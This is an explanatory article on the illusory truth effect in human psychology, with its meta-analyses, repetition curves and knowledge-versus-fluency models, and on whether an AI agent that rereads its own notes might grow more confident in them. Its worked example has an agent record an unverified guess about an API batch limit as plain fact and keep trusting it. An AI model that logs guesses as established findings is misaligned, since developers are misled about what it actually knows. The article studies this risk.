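# The illusory truth effect and AI agents that reread their own notes

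## What is the illusory truth effect, and why ask about it for an AI agent that rereads its notes?

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge a statement as truer after having met it before, without any new evidence for it. Psychologists also call it the truth effect or the repetition-induced truth effect. They have studied it for nearly fifty years, mostly with trivia. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026) also lists findings of it for rumours, opinions, product claims, health information and fake news. The effect is not large. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies and estimated it at a little over a third of a standard deviation, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report bigger effects.

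A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a long task by calling tools and reading the results. Many agents write notes to themselves and reread them at the start of each stretch of work, so an agent can read one of its own sentences hundreds of times, even if the sentence is wrong. It isn't obvious whether this repetition makes the agent more likely to treat the sentence as true, as it would a person, because a model retains what it has read in a very different way, if it retains it at all.

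### The 1977 experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated the illusory truth effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977). According to Henderson's doctoral thesis on the effect, they started from the observation that people readily judge the truth of things they know nothing about. Because people are very sensitive to how often they have met something, the three psychologists guessed that a plausible claim could enter a person's stock of knowledge through repetition alone.

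To test the guess, Hasher and colleagues needed claims that participants could neither confirm nor dismiss, so they chose plausible statements, on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, that most college students were unlikely to know. Some were true ("The thigh bone is the longest bone in the human body") and others false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"; it is a rodent). Students rated how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. They rated a second list two weeks later and a third two weeks after that. The later lists mixed statements from the first session with new ones. Accounts of the mix differ. Henderson reports an even split, as do Hassan and Barber (2021) in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, while another common account has twenty statements appearing on all three lists.

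The average rating for the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings for the rest did not change. Ratings rose for both true and false repeated statements.

The flat ratings for the unrepeated statements are important evidence that repetition raised the others. If the students had merely become more generous or more familiar with the task, their ratings of all the statements would have risen. Ratings also rose for false statements, which students would have marked down if they had looked up the answers between sessions. And the second and third sessions gave the students no new reason to believe the repeated statements. A claim may deserve more credence when an independent witness repeats it, but here the same experimenters presented the claims again on another list.

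The experiment could not show why repetition made statements seem truer. Hasher and colleagues concluded that people use frequency itself as a criterion of truth. Most researchers now favour an explanation based on processing fluency, in which having seen a statement before makes it easier to read or understand, and that ease makes people more likely to believe it.

### The standard design and its two measures

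Later researchers kept the same basic design. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) describe its usual form in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. In the exposure phase, participants read or hear a set of statements. In the test phase, they judge the truth of a second set, roughly half repeated from the first and half new. The test phase can follow immediately or up to several months later.

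Studies vary within this outline. During exposure, some ask participants only to read the statements, while others have them rate how interesting the statements are or sort them by topic. The exposure task can affect the result. Henderson notes that in some direct comparisons, people who judged truth during exposure showed no effect afterwards, although the students in the 1977 study judged truth from the start and did show one. Truth ratings usually use a six- or seven-point scale. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) used a scale from 1, "definitely false", to 7, "definitely true". Other studies use a slider or a choice between true and false.

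Experimenters also choose statements whose truth ratings have room to change. Ye and colleagues describe two kinds that studies typically use: ambiguous statements, which pretests show participants are unlikely to know to be true or false, and neutral statements, which people are equally likely to call true whether they see the true or the false version. Mixing repeated and new statements in the test also has a purpose. Henderson reports that the effect failed to appear when every statement on the test list was a repeat, which suggests that people may notice a statement's familiarity only when other statements are unfamiliar.

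There are two ways to put a number on the effect, and Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, set them apart in the first meta-analysis of the field. The between-items measure compares different statements at the same moment, the old against the new:

$$E_{\text{between}} = \bar{r}_{\text{old, test}} - \bar{r}_{\text{new, test}}$$

The within-items measure follows the same statements from their first encounter to their second:

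$$E_{\text{within}} = \bar{r}_{\text{old, test}} - \bar{r}_{\text{old, exposure}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is an average truth rating. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14, so the between-items effect was 0.38 points on the seven-point scale.

The within-items and between-items measures can give different results. In a made-up example, participants become more sceptical between the phases, which lowers every rating by 0.3, while repetition raises the ratings of repeated statements by 0.4. Statements that averaged 4.0 at exposure would then average 4.1 at test, and comparable new statements would average 3.7. The within-items measure would be 0.1 and the between-items measure 0.4. They differ because the within-items measure includes any general change in mood between the phases, which cancels out when repeated and new statements are compared at test.

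The between-items measure can mislead if the old statements were more believable to begin with, so experimenters rotate which statements are old and which are new. Hassan and Barber divided 100 statements into ten sets and ran ten versions of their experiment, so that across participants each set served equally often as old and as new. The within-items measure does not need this rotation, but it requires a truth rating at first encounter, and asking for that rating may change the effect under study. Dechêne and colleagues add that researchers assume different mental processes behind the two measures, so a result on one does not automatically apply to the other.

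### What a language model keeps and what an agent writes down

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they then stay the same from one request to the next. Developers do train new versions, sometimes on records of earlier use, but an agent's work does not normally trigger that training.

This differs greatly from the students' situation. A student who read about the capybara in the first session still had a memory of it, however faint, two weeks later. A model with fixed weights keeps no such memory, so it can use something it read last week only if that text is in its context again.

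"In front of it" means in the context window, the text a language model can use when it produces its next output. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents, the results of tool calls and whatever the model has written so far in the session. All of this forms one sequence with a maximum length.

The model produces its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, and the software around it picks one. An experimenter can therefore measure how strongly a model holds a claim in two ways. She can ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability that the model assigns to "yes" before any word appears, which is the answer probability. Or she can ask the model how sure it is and record its reply, such as "90 per cent", which is its stated confidence. The model generates that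 reply in the same way as any other text, so it may not match the answer probability. For example, a model could assign 0.7 to "yes" and write that it is 95 per cent certain. The human experiments have only the second kind of measurement, because people report their truth ratings. Both kinds are possible with models in principle, though some commercial services don't show the probabilities to outsiders.

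Fixed weights also make the within-items measure cleaner. An experimenter can ask the model a question without the claim in its context window, then ask again in a fresh window with the claim added. The first question can't affect the second answer, as it could with a student.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop. The model requests a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the window, and the model continues from there. Long jobs outgrow the window or last for days, so agents commonly save text outside it, such as a file of lessons learned or a summary of progress. When a new window opens, the software loads all of the saved text or only the entries that look relevant. A self-authored note is text that the agent wrote earlier and the software loads into a later window. Loading the unchanged note into a new window is a reload. If the agent writes the note's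 claim again in a log, plan or summary, the new copy is a restatement.

### One failed call and two hundred windows

Suppose an agent moves a company's sales records into an accounting system every day through an export API, an interface that lets one program pass data to another. One morning it sends a batch of 140 rows and the call fails because of a timeout. The server was busy and did not answer within the time allowed, so a batch of 40 rows would have failed too. But the error message is vague and the batch was larger than usual, so the agent writes in its notes file, "The export API rejects batches over 100 rows."

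The note doesn't include a date, an error message, or any sign that the agent was guessing from a single failure. Over the following months, the software loads the note, unchanged, into 200 context windows. In each one, the agent splits its exports into batches of 100 rows or fewer, and those calls succeed. They would have succeeded whether or not the API had a limit at 100, so they are no evidence for the limit, and the agent never sends the larger batch that would expose the mistake. By window 200, the original failed call is still the only evidence for the claim.

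Suppose a developer now asks the agent about the limit and gets a very confident answer. Repetition might have contributed to that confidence, but the word covers several different things here.

One is the number of reloads. Each of the 200 windows contains a single copy of the note, and the windows follow one another in time, much as the students' sessions did. A fair test of whether the model assigns a higher answer probability to the claim in window 200 than in window 2 would give both windows the same instructions, task and single copy of the note, so that only the agent's history differed.

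A separate kind of repetition happens within one window. If the agent in window 57 repeats the claim in its plan for the day, a log entry and a progress summary, the window holds four copies, counting the original, and the model has them all available at once. To study this in-context repetition, one would compare a window containing one copy with an otherwise similar window containing several. The nearest human case is probably an exposure phase that includes repeats. Hassan and Barber showed some statements up to nine times in a single session, though one at a time, and collected truth ratings a week later. Researchers have begun to run the experiment on models. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* was an early attempt. More recently, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, put an exposure phase and a test phase into a single context,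 in the form of a simulated social media feed. They also checked whether repetition raised truth ratings in particular or all ratings together, which would be a mere exposure effect.

An agent's trust in a note might also depend on who wrote it. The agent wrote the note about the 100-row limit itself. It might trust the same sentence less if a colleague had pasted it in, or more if it came from the API's documentation. Each trial needs only one window and one copy of the sentence, with a different label for its source. The standard human design doesn't test this, because its participants judge statements that the experimenter supplies.

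These tend to occur together in a working agent. The agent restates the claim in a progress summary, the software saves the summary beside the original note, and the next reload brings in two copies of the claim, both written by the agent. If the agent then won't give up the claim in window 200, the developer can't tell from that alone which of them is responsible. It may be none of them, because the agent might believe whatever its notes file contains and have been just as sure about the 100-row limit the first time it read the note back.

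## How large is the effect in people, and how does it grow with repetition?

One earlier exposure to a statement raises its average truth rating by roughly a quarter to half a point on a six- or seven-point scale. Each further exposure adds less than the one before, and the effect of a single exposure fades over the following weeks. Researchers know most about the effect of a single exposure, but even that estimate depends heavily on how they correct for missing and unpublished results.

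### Two meta-analyses

Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies in 2010 and estimated the effect at 0.50 standard deviations between items and 0.39 within items. Ye and colleagues pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants, using only the between-items measure. They left out studies that showed people a statement more than once before the test, so their estimate is the effect of one earlier exposure.

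Both teams divided the difference in ratings by a standard deviation to get the standardized difference, *d*, which let them combine studies that used different scales. Ye and colleagues report Hedges' *g*, a version that shrinks *d* slightly when the sample is small. Their average was 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44) after they corrected for small-study effects. Before the correction it was 0.57, according to their reply to reviewers in the article's *Peer Review File*.

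The correction makes a large difference because small studies give noisy results. If journals mostly publish significant findings, the small studies that reach print will tend to be those that overestimated the effect. Ye and colleagues found this pattern, with few small studies reporting non-significant results. They corrected for it with a method called PEESE, which fits a line relating each study's effect to its squared standard error:

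$$g_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 SE_i^2 + \text{error}$$

The intercept, $\beta_0$, is the predicted effect for a study with no sampling error. Ye and colleagues warn that the method becomes less accurate when studies differ widely, as these do.

Dechêne and colleagues made no such correction, so their 0.50 is best compared with the uncorrected 0.57. The lower figure of 0.37 isn't evidence that the effect has weakened since 2010. Dechêne and colleagues reported that their plot of effects against precision looked symmetrical, which would suggest little publication bias. But Henderson and colleagues note in their systematic map that the 2010 article didn't include the plot or a formal test of it.

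An effect of 0.37 standard deviations is about a quarter of a point on the six-point scale used by Hassan and Barber, whose participants' average ratings of new statements had a standard deviation of about two-thirds of a point. That is enough to move an average of 3.70 to about 3.95. The differences in published studies are usually larger. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson and colleagues looked at 17 studies published since 2010 that used six- or seven-point scales. The differences ranged from 0.13 to 1.30 points and averaged 0.45, before any correction for publication bias. A shift of this size might sway someone who was undecided, but it is much too small to turn a typical rating of 2 into a 5.

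### When the effect is larger or smaller

The average hides a lot of variation. The variances that Ye and colleagues estimate imply that true effects differ from one another with a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is more than the average effect itself. Some of that spread may come from dividing by standard deviations that themselves differ between studies. But much of it reflects what participants did and saw during the exposure phase:

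| Condition during exposure | Average effect (*g*) | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants judged truth | 0.10 | 78 |
| Participants did another task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 213 |
| Participants only read or listened | 0.47 | 73 |
| Plain statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
| No cue about truth | 0.43 | 287 |
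| Cue that the statement was true | 0.70 | 33 |
| Cue that the statement was false | −0.18 | 40 |

The negative value means that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones when the repeated statements had been marked as false at exposure. Ye and colleagues also found a larger effect when statements stayed on screen for more than five seconds, but that difference weakened when they used another method to fill in missing data. The effect did not differ reliably between true and false statements, or between statements people read and statements they heard. Together, the factors the researchers examined accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation between studies.

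Rewording could matter when an agent restates its note, but the evidence conflicts. Dechêne and colleagues found a smaller effect for paraphrases (0.22) than for exact repeats (0.53). Ye and colleagues found a larger effect for paraphrases (0.63) than for exact repeats (0.36), but the difference was not significant. The two paraphrase estimates come from only 6 and 16 effect sizes, respectively, so neither is reliable.

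### What the reviewers disputed

Ye and colleagues' first submitted manuscript covered 108 studies and 195 effect sizes and did not correct for small-study effects. The statistical reviewer objected that the average was probably inflated. Ye and colleagues had thought that the available corrections would not work with their model, which allows for several effects from the same study. The reviewer disagreed and recommended a correction called PEESE, which Ye and colleagues adopted. Without this correction, the published estimate would have been about 50% larger.

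Other reviewers questioned how the team had coded warnings that some statements might be false. Many papers do not report whether participants received a warning, and the team had first counted all of these as studies without one. Ye and colleagues recoded them as missing. Warnings had made a difference in the first analysis but did not in the new one. They still made no difference when the team applied the old coding to the enlarged data set, so the earlier result had depended on which studies the team included and how they modelled them. A difference between laboratory and online studies also disappeared in the revision.

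These reversals support a more general objection from a third reviewer, who was uneasy about drawing conclusions from studies with such different methods. The reviewer asked how conditions act together, for instance whether a warning matters more when people have longer to read. Ye and colleagues tested this and found nothing significant, but some combinations had only two or three effect sizes. They now describe their results on individual conditions as indications of relative importance. The findings for truth judgements and for false cues are the safest, because they are large and held up under every method the team used to fill in missing data.

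### Missing numbers in older papers

Henderson and colleagues had planned to update the 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues. They gave up after three coders checked a random selection of its papers and found that many did not report enough to calculate an effect size. Some gave no measure of how much ratings varied, and others reported repetition only as part of a more complicated analysis. For 23 of the 51 studies, Dechêne and colleagues had filled in missing standard deviations using the studies that did report them.

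Henderson and colleagues thought it unsafe to estimate missing standard deviations from the studies that reported them. Researchers who report standard deviations may also measure more carefully and so get less variable ratings. If so, applying their smaller standard deviations to other studies would make the average effect too large. Studies also differ in their rating scales and numbers of statements, both of which affect how much ratings vary. Dechêne and colleagues could not supply their coded data, so nobody could check how much the estimates had affected the result. Henderson and colleagues concluded that a valid meta-analysis of the whole literature was impossible, and catalogued the studies instead.

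Ye and colleagues faced the same problem. They had to fill in standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effect sizes, and for 282 they had to fill in the correlation between people's ratings of old and new statements. None of the articles reported that correlation, although the team could sometimes calculate it from raw data. It has little influence on the effect size itself if old and new ratings vary by similar amounts, but it changes the estimated sampling variance:

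$$V_d = \left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{d^2}{2n}\right)2(1-r)$$

Here *n* is the number of participants and *r* is the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.4 and the analyst assumes 0.8, the calculated variance is a third of the correct value. The study then gets too much weight in the average, and the small-study correction also changes because it depends on the same variance.

Ye and colleagues addressed part of the criticism in their 2026 analysis. They filled in missing standard deviations with values from studies that used the same kind of rating scale, repeated the calculation with the lowest and highest values reported in other studies, and published their data. The corrected average stayed between 0.35 and 0.44, so careless guesses about variability can't explain the whole effect. But they could not include studies that didn't report even average ratings, and they acknowledge that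 filling in the correlations may make the estimate look more certain than it is. They also judged that 139 of the 182 studies raised some concern about bias, mainly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. It is reasonable to conclude that one exposure has a small positive effect on average, but the estimate may not be accurate to two decimal places.

### Up to 27 exposures

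An agent may load a note hundreds of times, so knowing the effect of one earlier exposure is not enough. Hassan and Barber could find only four studies that used more than three repetitions, and the results conflicted. They ran two experiments with more repetitions.

In the first experiment, participants saw 50 little-known trivia statements in random order and rated how interesting each was. Ten statements appeared once, ten three times, and the rest five, seven or nine times. A week later, the participants rated the truth of those 50 statements and 50 new ones on a six-point scale. In the second experiment, participants saw each of 32 statements 1, 9, 18 or 27 times, which took over an hour, and a week later rated the truth of those statements and 32 new ones. All the statements in both experiments were true, because Hassan and Barber did not want to leave anyone with false beliefs.

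| Earlier exposures | Mean truth rating, first experiment (51 people) | Mean truth rating, second experiment (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

A single earlier exposure added 0.51 points in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second, about half of the total rise in each. Eight more exposures added 0.42 and 0.52. The 18 exposures after that added only 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

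Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic. If *n* is the number of earlier exposures, the rating follows

$$\bar{r}(n) \approx a + b\log(n+1)$$

and goes up by the same amount each time *n* + 1 doubles. For each participant, they compared how well ratings tracked the number of exposures and how well they tracked its logarithm. The logarithm did better, with an average correlation of 0.56 against 0.47 in the second experiment.

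That comparison rules out a steady rise, but a logarithm doesn't fit the averages very well either. In the second experiment, going from no exposures to one doubled *n* + 1 and added 0.62 points. Going from 1 exposure to 27 is nearly four more doublings, and it added 0.61 points in total, or about 0.16 per doubling. The first exposure therefore added much more, relative to the later ones, than a logarithmic curve would predict. Hassan and Barber point out that a logarithm would in theory let ratings rise forever, but that ratings seemed to level off after nine exposures, and a curve with a ceiling would fit the data at least as well.

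If an agent responded to reloads as these participants responded to exposures, about half of the rise in its confidence would come by the second time it read the note, and most of the rest by the tenth. A developer who compared window 10 with window 200 would see little change. This assumes that the curve stays flat beyond 27 exposures, which these experiments didn't test. It also assumes that the effect of reloads can accumulate in a model with fixed weights.

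Hassan and Barber also packed all their exposures into one session, while an agent's reloads may be days apart. An experiment by Arkes and colleagues, which Hassan and Barber review, is a closer match because participants judged the same statements in six separate sessions. Truth ratings rose between the first and second sessions, and no later session differed significantly from the one before it. Arkes and colleagues concluded that only the first repetition matters. Hassan and Barber reply that comparing neighbouring sessions can easily miss small gains. Their own participants rated statements seen three and five times almost identically, but rated those seen nine times significantly higher than those seen once.

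Repetition can also make people suspicious. In another study that Hassan and Barber discuss, Koch and Zerback placed a claim about microcredit up to seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. Repetition made readers more inclined to believe the claim, but it also made them trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them, which counteracted the increase in belief.

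### From a few minutes to a month

In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson and colleagues followed people for a month to see how long the effect of one exposure lasts. The study was a Registered Report, which means the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected data, so a null result would not have prevented publication.

The participants first sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, without judging their truth. They then rated the truth of 16 of those statements and 16 new ones immediately, and did the same after a day, a week and a month. Each test used different statements, so no rating could reflect exposure during an earlier test. Henderson and colleagues analysed data from 567 people, 507 of whom completed the final test.

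Repeated statements received higher ratings than new ones at all four intervals, but the advantage shrank over time. The researchers modeled the odds that a rating would fall above any given point on the scale. In log odds, the advantage averaged 0.57 across the four tests. Compared with the immediate test, it was 0.47 lower after a day and 0.67 lower after a week. Those figures imply an advantage of a little over 1 immediately, about 0.6 after a day and about 0.4 after a week, with a smaller one still after a month. The odds of scoring above a given point were roughly three times as high for a repeated statement as for a new one in the immediate test, and about one and a half times as high a week later.

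Hassan and Barber found a difference of more than half a point a week after a single exposure. Henderson and colleagues found a smaller average difference, 0.38 points across all their intervals, even though they used a longer scale and included an immediate test. Each of Hassan and Barber's experiments had about fifty people, so their results are a better guide to how the effect grows with repetition than to how large it is.

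Neither meta-analysis showed this steady decline. Dechêne and colleagues found almost the same effect within a day as after more than a week. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.46 with no delay and 0.25 after more than a week, but the values in between did not fall steadily and few of the differences were significant. Both meta-analyses mostly compared different studies, in which the statements and tasks changed along with the delay. Henderson and colleagues compared the same people at different delays, using the same kind of material, so their result is the stronger evidence that the effect fades.

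Earlier studies that directly compared short and long delays had produced conflicting results. Silva and colleagues found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week. Nadarevic and Erdfelder found no effect after ten minutes and a clear one after a week, but their participants had judged whether the statements were true when they first saw them, which seems to suppress the effect for a short time.

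## Does repetition raise belief in statements people know to be false?

Repetition makes people somewhat more likely to believe statements that contradict what they know, though they still call most of those statements false. Most of the experiments described so far avoided this question by using trivia that few participants knew. The question matters for an agent because a note can contradict something the model learned in training, and a developer might hope the model would then ignore the note.

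Psychologists long expected that repetition would not raise belief in statements people know to be false. Dechêne and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the effect seemed to require ambiguous statements, because people who knew the answer would use it. Psychologists call it knowledge neglect when people fail to use what they know in judging a statement.

### Checking what people know

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested whether knowledge protects people from the effect by comparing statements about well-known facts with statements about obscure ones. They chose the facts using norms, which record how many people in other samples know each answer. One false statement was "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", which most people know is wrong. Participants also answered multiple-choice questions at the end, as a second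 check on their knowledge. Repetition made statements seem truer whether or not people knew the facts.

Both checks have weaknesses. Norms describe what other people know, so some participants will not know a "known" fact. Multiple-choice questions test the participants, but only after they have read the false statements, and a person who has come to believe one may answer incorrectly as a result. The researchers would then conclude that she never knew the fact, and would miss a case in which repetition made someone believe a statement she had known to be false.

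In a 2020 study, *Repetition increases perceived truth even for known falsehoods*, Fazio measured participants' knowledge before the experimental session. According to an extract published by Ethical Psychology, participants still rated repeated falsehoods as truer than new ones, even when both contradicted what they knew. Fazio, Barber and colleagues also tested knowledge first in *Creating illusions of knowledge*. They asked participants general-knowledge questions two weeks before giving them fictional stories containing errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb".

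Three experiments by Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, show how often people actually switch from "false" to "true". Their 618 participants, all German speakers, rated how interesting 36 statements were, did a puzzle, and then judged 72 statements as true or false. In an earlier study, people had judged the "known" statements correctly 89 per cent of the time and the "unknown" ones 52 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. Schmidt and Heck told some participants that most of the statements were true and others that most were false, so the three experiments produced six groups. A simple average across those groups gives these figures:

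| Type of statement | Called "true" when new | Called "true" when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Known, false | 21% | 31% |
| Unknown, false | 41% | 51% |
| Unknown, true | 53% | 61% |
| Known, true | 77% | 81% |

One earlier exposure produced about ten extra "true" answers per hundred judgments of a known falsehood, with a range of 4 to 15 across the groups. In every group, participants still called most known falsehoods false.

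### Statements almost nobody believes

In 2018, Pennycook and colleagues tested statements that hardly anyone believes, such as "The Earth is a perfect square", and found no effect of repetition. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook tested statements at five levels of plausibility in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (2019). They detected an effect in the middle of the range but none for the most and least plausible statements.

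They argued that repetition may add the same amount to how true any statement feels, but that true-or-false answers can't show the change for statements almost everyone accepts or rejects. Suppose the feeling follows a bell curve across people, who answer "true" when it passes some threshold. If repetition adds a fifth of a standard deviation, the share of people calling a statement true will rise from 50 to 58 per cent, or from 5 to only about 7 per cent, a change that a small experiment would easily miss.

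Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, looked for the missing effect with a finer measure and more repetition. They took the 16 least plausible statements from the 2019 study, each of which at most a fifth of people had called true. Each of 232 participants saw eight of the statements five times and then rated all 16 on a scale from −50 ("definitely false") to +50 ("definitely true"). The average rating was −43.57 for new statements and −41.21 for repeated ones.

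The difference is about two points on a hundred-point scale, and both averages are well toward the "false" end. This supports the claim that repetition has some influence on belief in even absurd statements, but it doesn't establish that the influence is as strong as it is for plausible ones. Lacassagne and colleagues also changed the scale and the number of exposures together, so they could not tell which change revealed the effect.

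Only 53 per cent of Lacassagne and colleagues' participants rated the repeated statements higher on average. Another 19 per cent showed no difference, nearly all of them because they rated everything at or near −50, and 28 per cent rated the repeated statements lower. The researchers suggest that some people may take familiarity as a sign of falsehood when every statement is absurd. That's possible, but with only eight statements in each condition, ordinary noise would also lead some people to rate the repeated ones lower. The researchers report that the average difference in this group was significantly different from zero, which is unsurprising because the group was selected for having negative differences.

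### Claims that oppose people's convictions

A conviction might protect people from the effect of repetition better than a remembered fact, since people have a reason to defend their convictions. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, tested this with Americans who accepted climate science. Participants answered questions about their attitudes to climate science, read claims about climate and weather, and spent 15 minutes on other tasks. They then rated these claims and new ones on a six-point scale, with 3.5 as the midpoint between false and true.

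In the first experiment, 47 people who endorsed climate science gave sceptical claims an average rating of 2.88 when the claims were new and 3.37 when they were repeated. In the second, 110 such people gave average ratings of 3.18 and 3.78. Repetition also raised ratings of claims that agreed with climate science, and the increases for the two kinds of claim did not differ significantly.

The second experiment is the clearest case of repetition moving an average from the "false" half of the scale to the "true" half. But some participants may not have recognised the sceptical claims as sceptical. When Jiang and colleagues used each participant's own classification of the claims, the estimated averages were lower, at 2.46 for new sceptical claims and 3.14 for repeated ones, both below the midpoint. The estimated rise of 0.68 points is also imprecise, and one of the paper's two confidence intervals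 for it includes zero.

The researchers also looked at the 36 participants most worried about climate change. Their average rating of sceptical claims rose from 2.97 for new claims to 3.50 for repeated ones, the midpoint of the scale. Each person's averages in this experiment came from only two repeated and two new sceptical claims, so it is uncertain exactly where the group's average for repeated claims falls relative to the midpoint.

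Opposing a claim is also different from knowing it to be false. Half of the sceptical claims in the first experiment were true, so participants who rated them higher after repetition were not necessarily ignoring something they knew. The study is good evidence that a general commitment to climate science doesn't stop repetition from raising belief in particular claims, but weaker evidence that repetition does so for claims people know to be false.

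### Two models of a truth judgment

These experiments don't explain how someone who knows the right answer comes to give a wrong one. She may have tried to retrieve her knowledge, failed, and relied on familiarity instead, or she may have relied on familiarity without first consulting her knowledge. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues expressed each possibility as a multinomial processing tree, a model that treats every answer as the end of a path through several mental steps and assigns a probability to each step.

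Both models use the same three probabilities. *K* is the chance that a person uses knowledge, which always gives the correct answer. *F* is the chance that she relies on fluency, which always gives the answer "true". *G* is the chance that she guesses "true" when she uses neither.

In the knowledge-first model, she turns to fluency only if she hasn't used knowledge. The probability that she calls a repeated falsehood true is

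$$P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)G]$$

In the fluency-first model, she uses knowledge only if she hasn't relied on fluency:

$$P_{\text{fluency first}} = F + (1-F)(1-K)G$$

Suppose *K* = 0.6, *F* = 0.2 and *G* = 0.5, and fluency doesn't affect answers to new statements. Under both models, the chance of a "true" answer to a new falsehood is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. After repetition, it rises to 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.24 under the knowledge-first model and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.36 under the fluency-first model.

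For a true statement, however, the two models always make the same prediction, because knowledge and fluency both lead to "true". With the numbers above, the chance of that answer is 0.84 in either model. Testing which order is right therefore requires false statements, ideally ones that people know very well to be false. If *K* rises to 0.95, the knowledge-first model predicts that people will call a repeated falsehood true 3 per cent of the time, while the fluency-first model predicts 22 per cent.

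The order also affects accuracy. In the knowledge-first model, repetition increases "true" answers equally for true and false statements, so people remain as good as before at telling them apart. In the fluency-first model, repetition increases "true" answers more for false statements, so the gap between true and false statements shrinks from 0.60 to 0.48 in this example.

In 2015, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data well and the knowledge-first model did not. They concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they have the relevant knowledge. Schmidt and Heck count more than 800 citations of the article, but only a few studies that retested its models.

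### Does fluency really come first?

The 2015 comparison relied on the doubtful assumption that people are equally good at using knowledge about true and false statements. Recognising a true statement may only require finding a matching memory, whereas rejecting a false one requires finding the right memory and noticing the conflict. Some falsehoods are also much harder to catch than others. Schmidt and Heck point out that people would easily reject the Mediterranean as the largest ocean but might hesitate over the Atlantic.

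Relaxing this assumption can rescue the knowledge-first model. If *K* is 0.6 for true statements and 0.4 for false ones, it also predicts that people will call a repeated falsehood true 36 per cent of the time. Its prediction for a new falsehood rises from 20 to 30 per cent. The models therefore still differ, but an experiment needs many judgments to tell them apart.

Schmidt and Heck reanalysed the 2015 data with separate values of *K* for true and false statements, and the knowledge-first model then fitted well. They estimated that participants had used knowledge for 68 per cent of the known true statements but 26 per cent of the known false ones, though the second figure could plausibly be between 5 and 48 per cent. The original data therefore can't establish that fluency comes first.

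*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from seven existing data sets. The fluency-first and knowledge-first models did about equally well overall when they treated knowledge of true and false statements separately. A study of children and adults, which used 48 nature facts pitched at preschool, elementary-school and middle-school level (Vanderbilt University, 2020), favoured the fluency-first model. The 2019 plausibility study favoured the knowledge-first model.

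The 2025 paper then reported two new experiments. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods, and falsehoods so implausible that participants could be expected to reject them confidently. Repetition raised belief in all three. The increase was smallest for the implausible falsehoods, at 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for the plausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results closely, while the fluency-first model fitted them badly, even in a version in which repetition could have a different effect on implausible statements.

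The second experiment is less convincing. Before each statement, 126 students read either a helpful cue or an irrelevant one. For "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", the helpful cue was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Helpful cues made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones. The knowledge-first model implies that the effect of repetition should shrink as people use their knowledge more, but the effect stayed about the same size. That model still fitted better than its rival, but a statistical test rejected both.

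Schmidt and Heck's own experiments tend to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers varied the announced share of true statements because this should affect how people guess but not what they know. This variation gives the models more results to explain. The following table gives the *p*-value for each model's fit to the combined answers of all participants. A very low value means the model would rarely produce data like these.

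| Experiment | Participants | Knowledge first, equal knowledge | Knowledge first, separate knowledge | Fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 170 | 0.278 | 0.443 | 0.517 |
| Second | 208 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.138 |
| Third | 240 | below 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.334 |

For the second and third experiments, Schmidt and Heck decided in advance to reject a model only if its *p*-value fell below 0.01. By that rule, they rejected the original knowledge-first model twice but could not reject the revised version with separate knowledge. Neither the knowledge-first nor the fluency-first model is a special case of the other, and *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* (Gronau, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018) cites the 2015 pair as an example of this. Researchers therefore also compare the models using scores that penalise complexity. On those scores, the fluency-first model did best in all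 three experiments when Schmidt and Heck combined everyone's answers. When they allowed for differences between individuals, the revised knowledge-first model did best in the first two experiments and the fluency-first model did best in the third.

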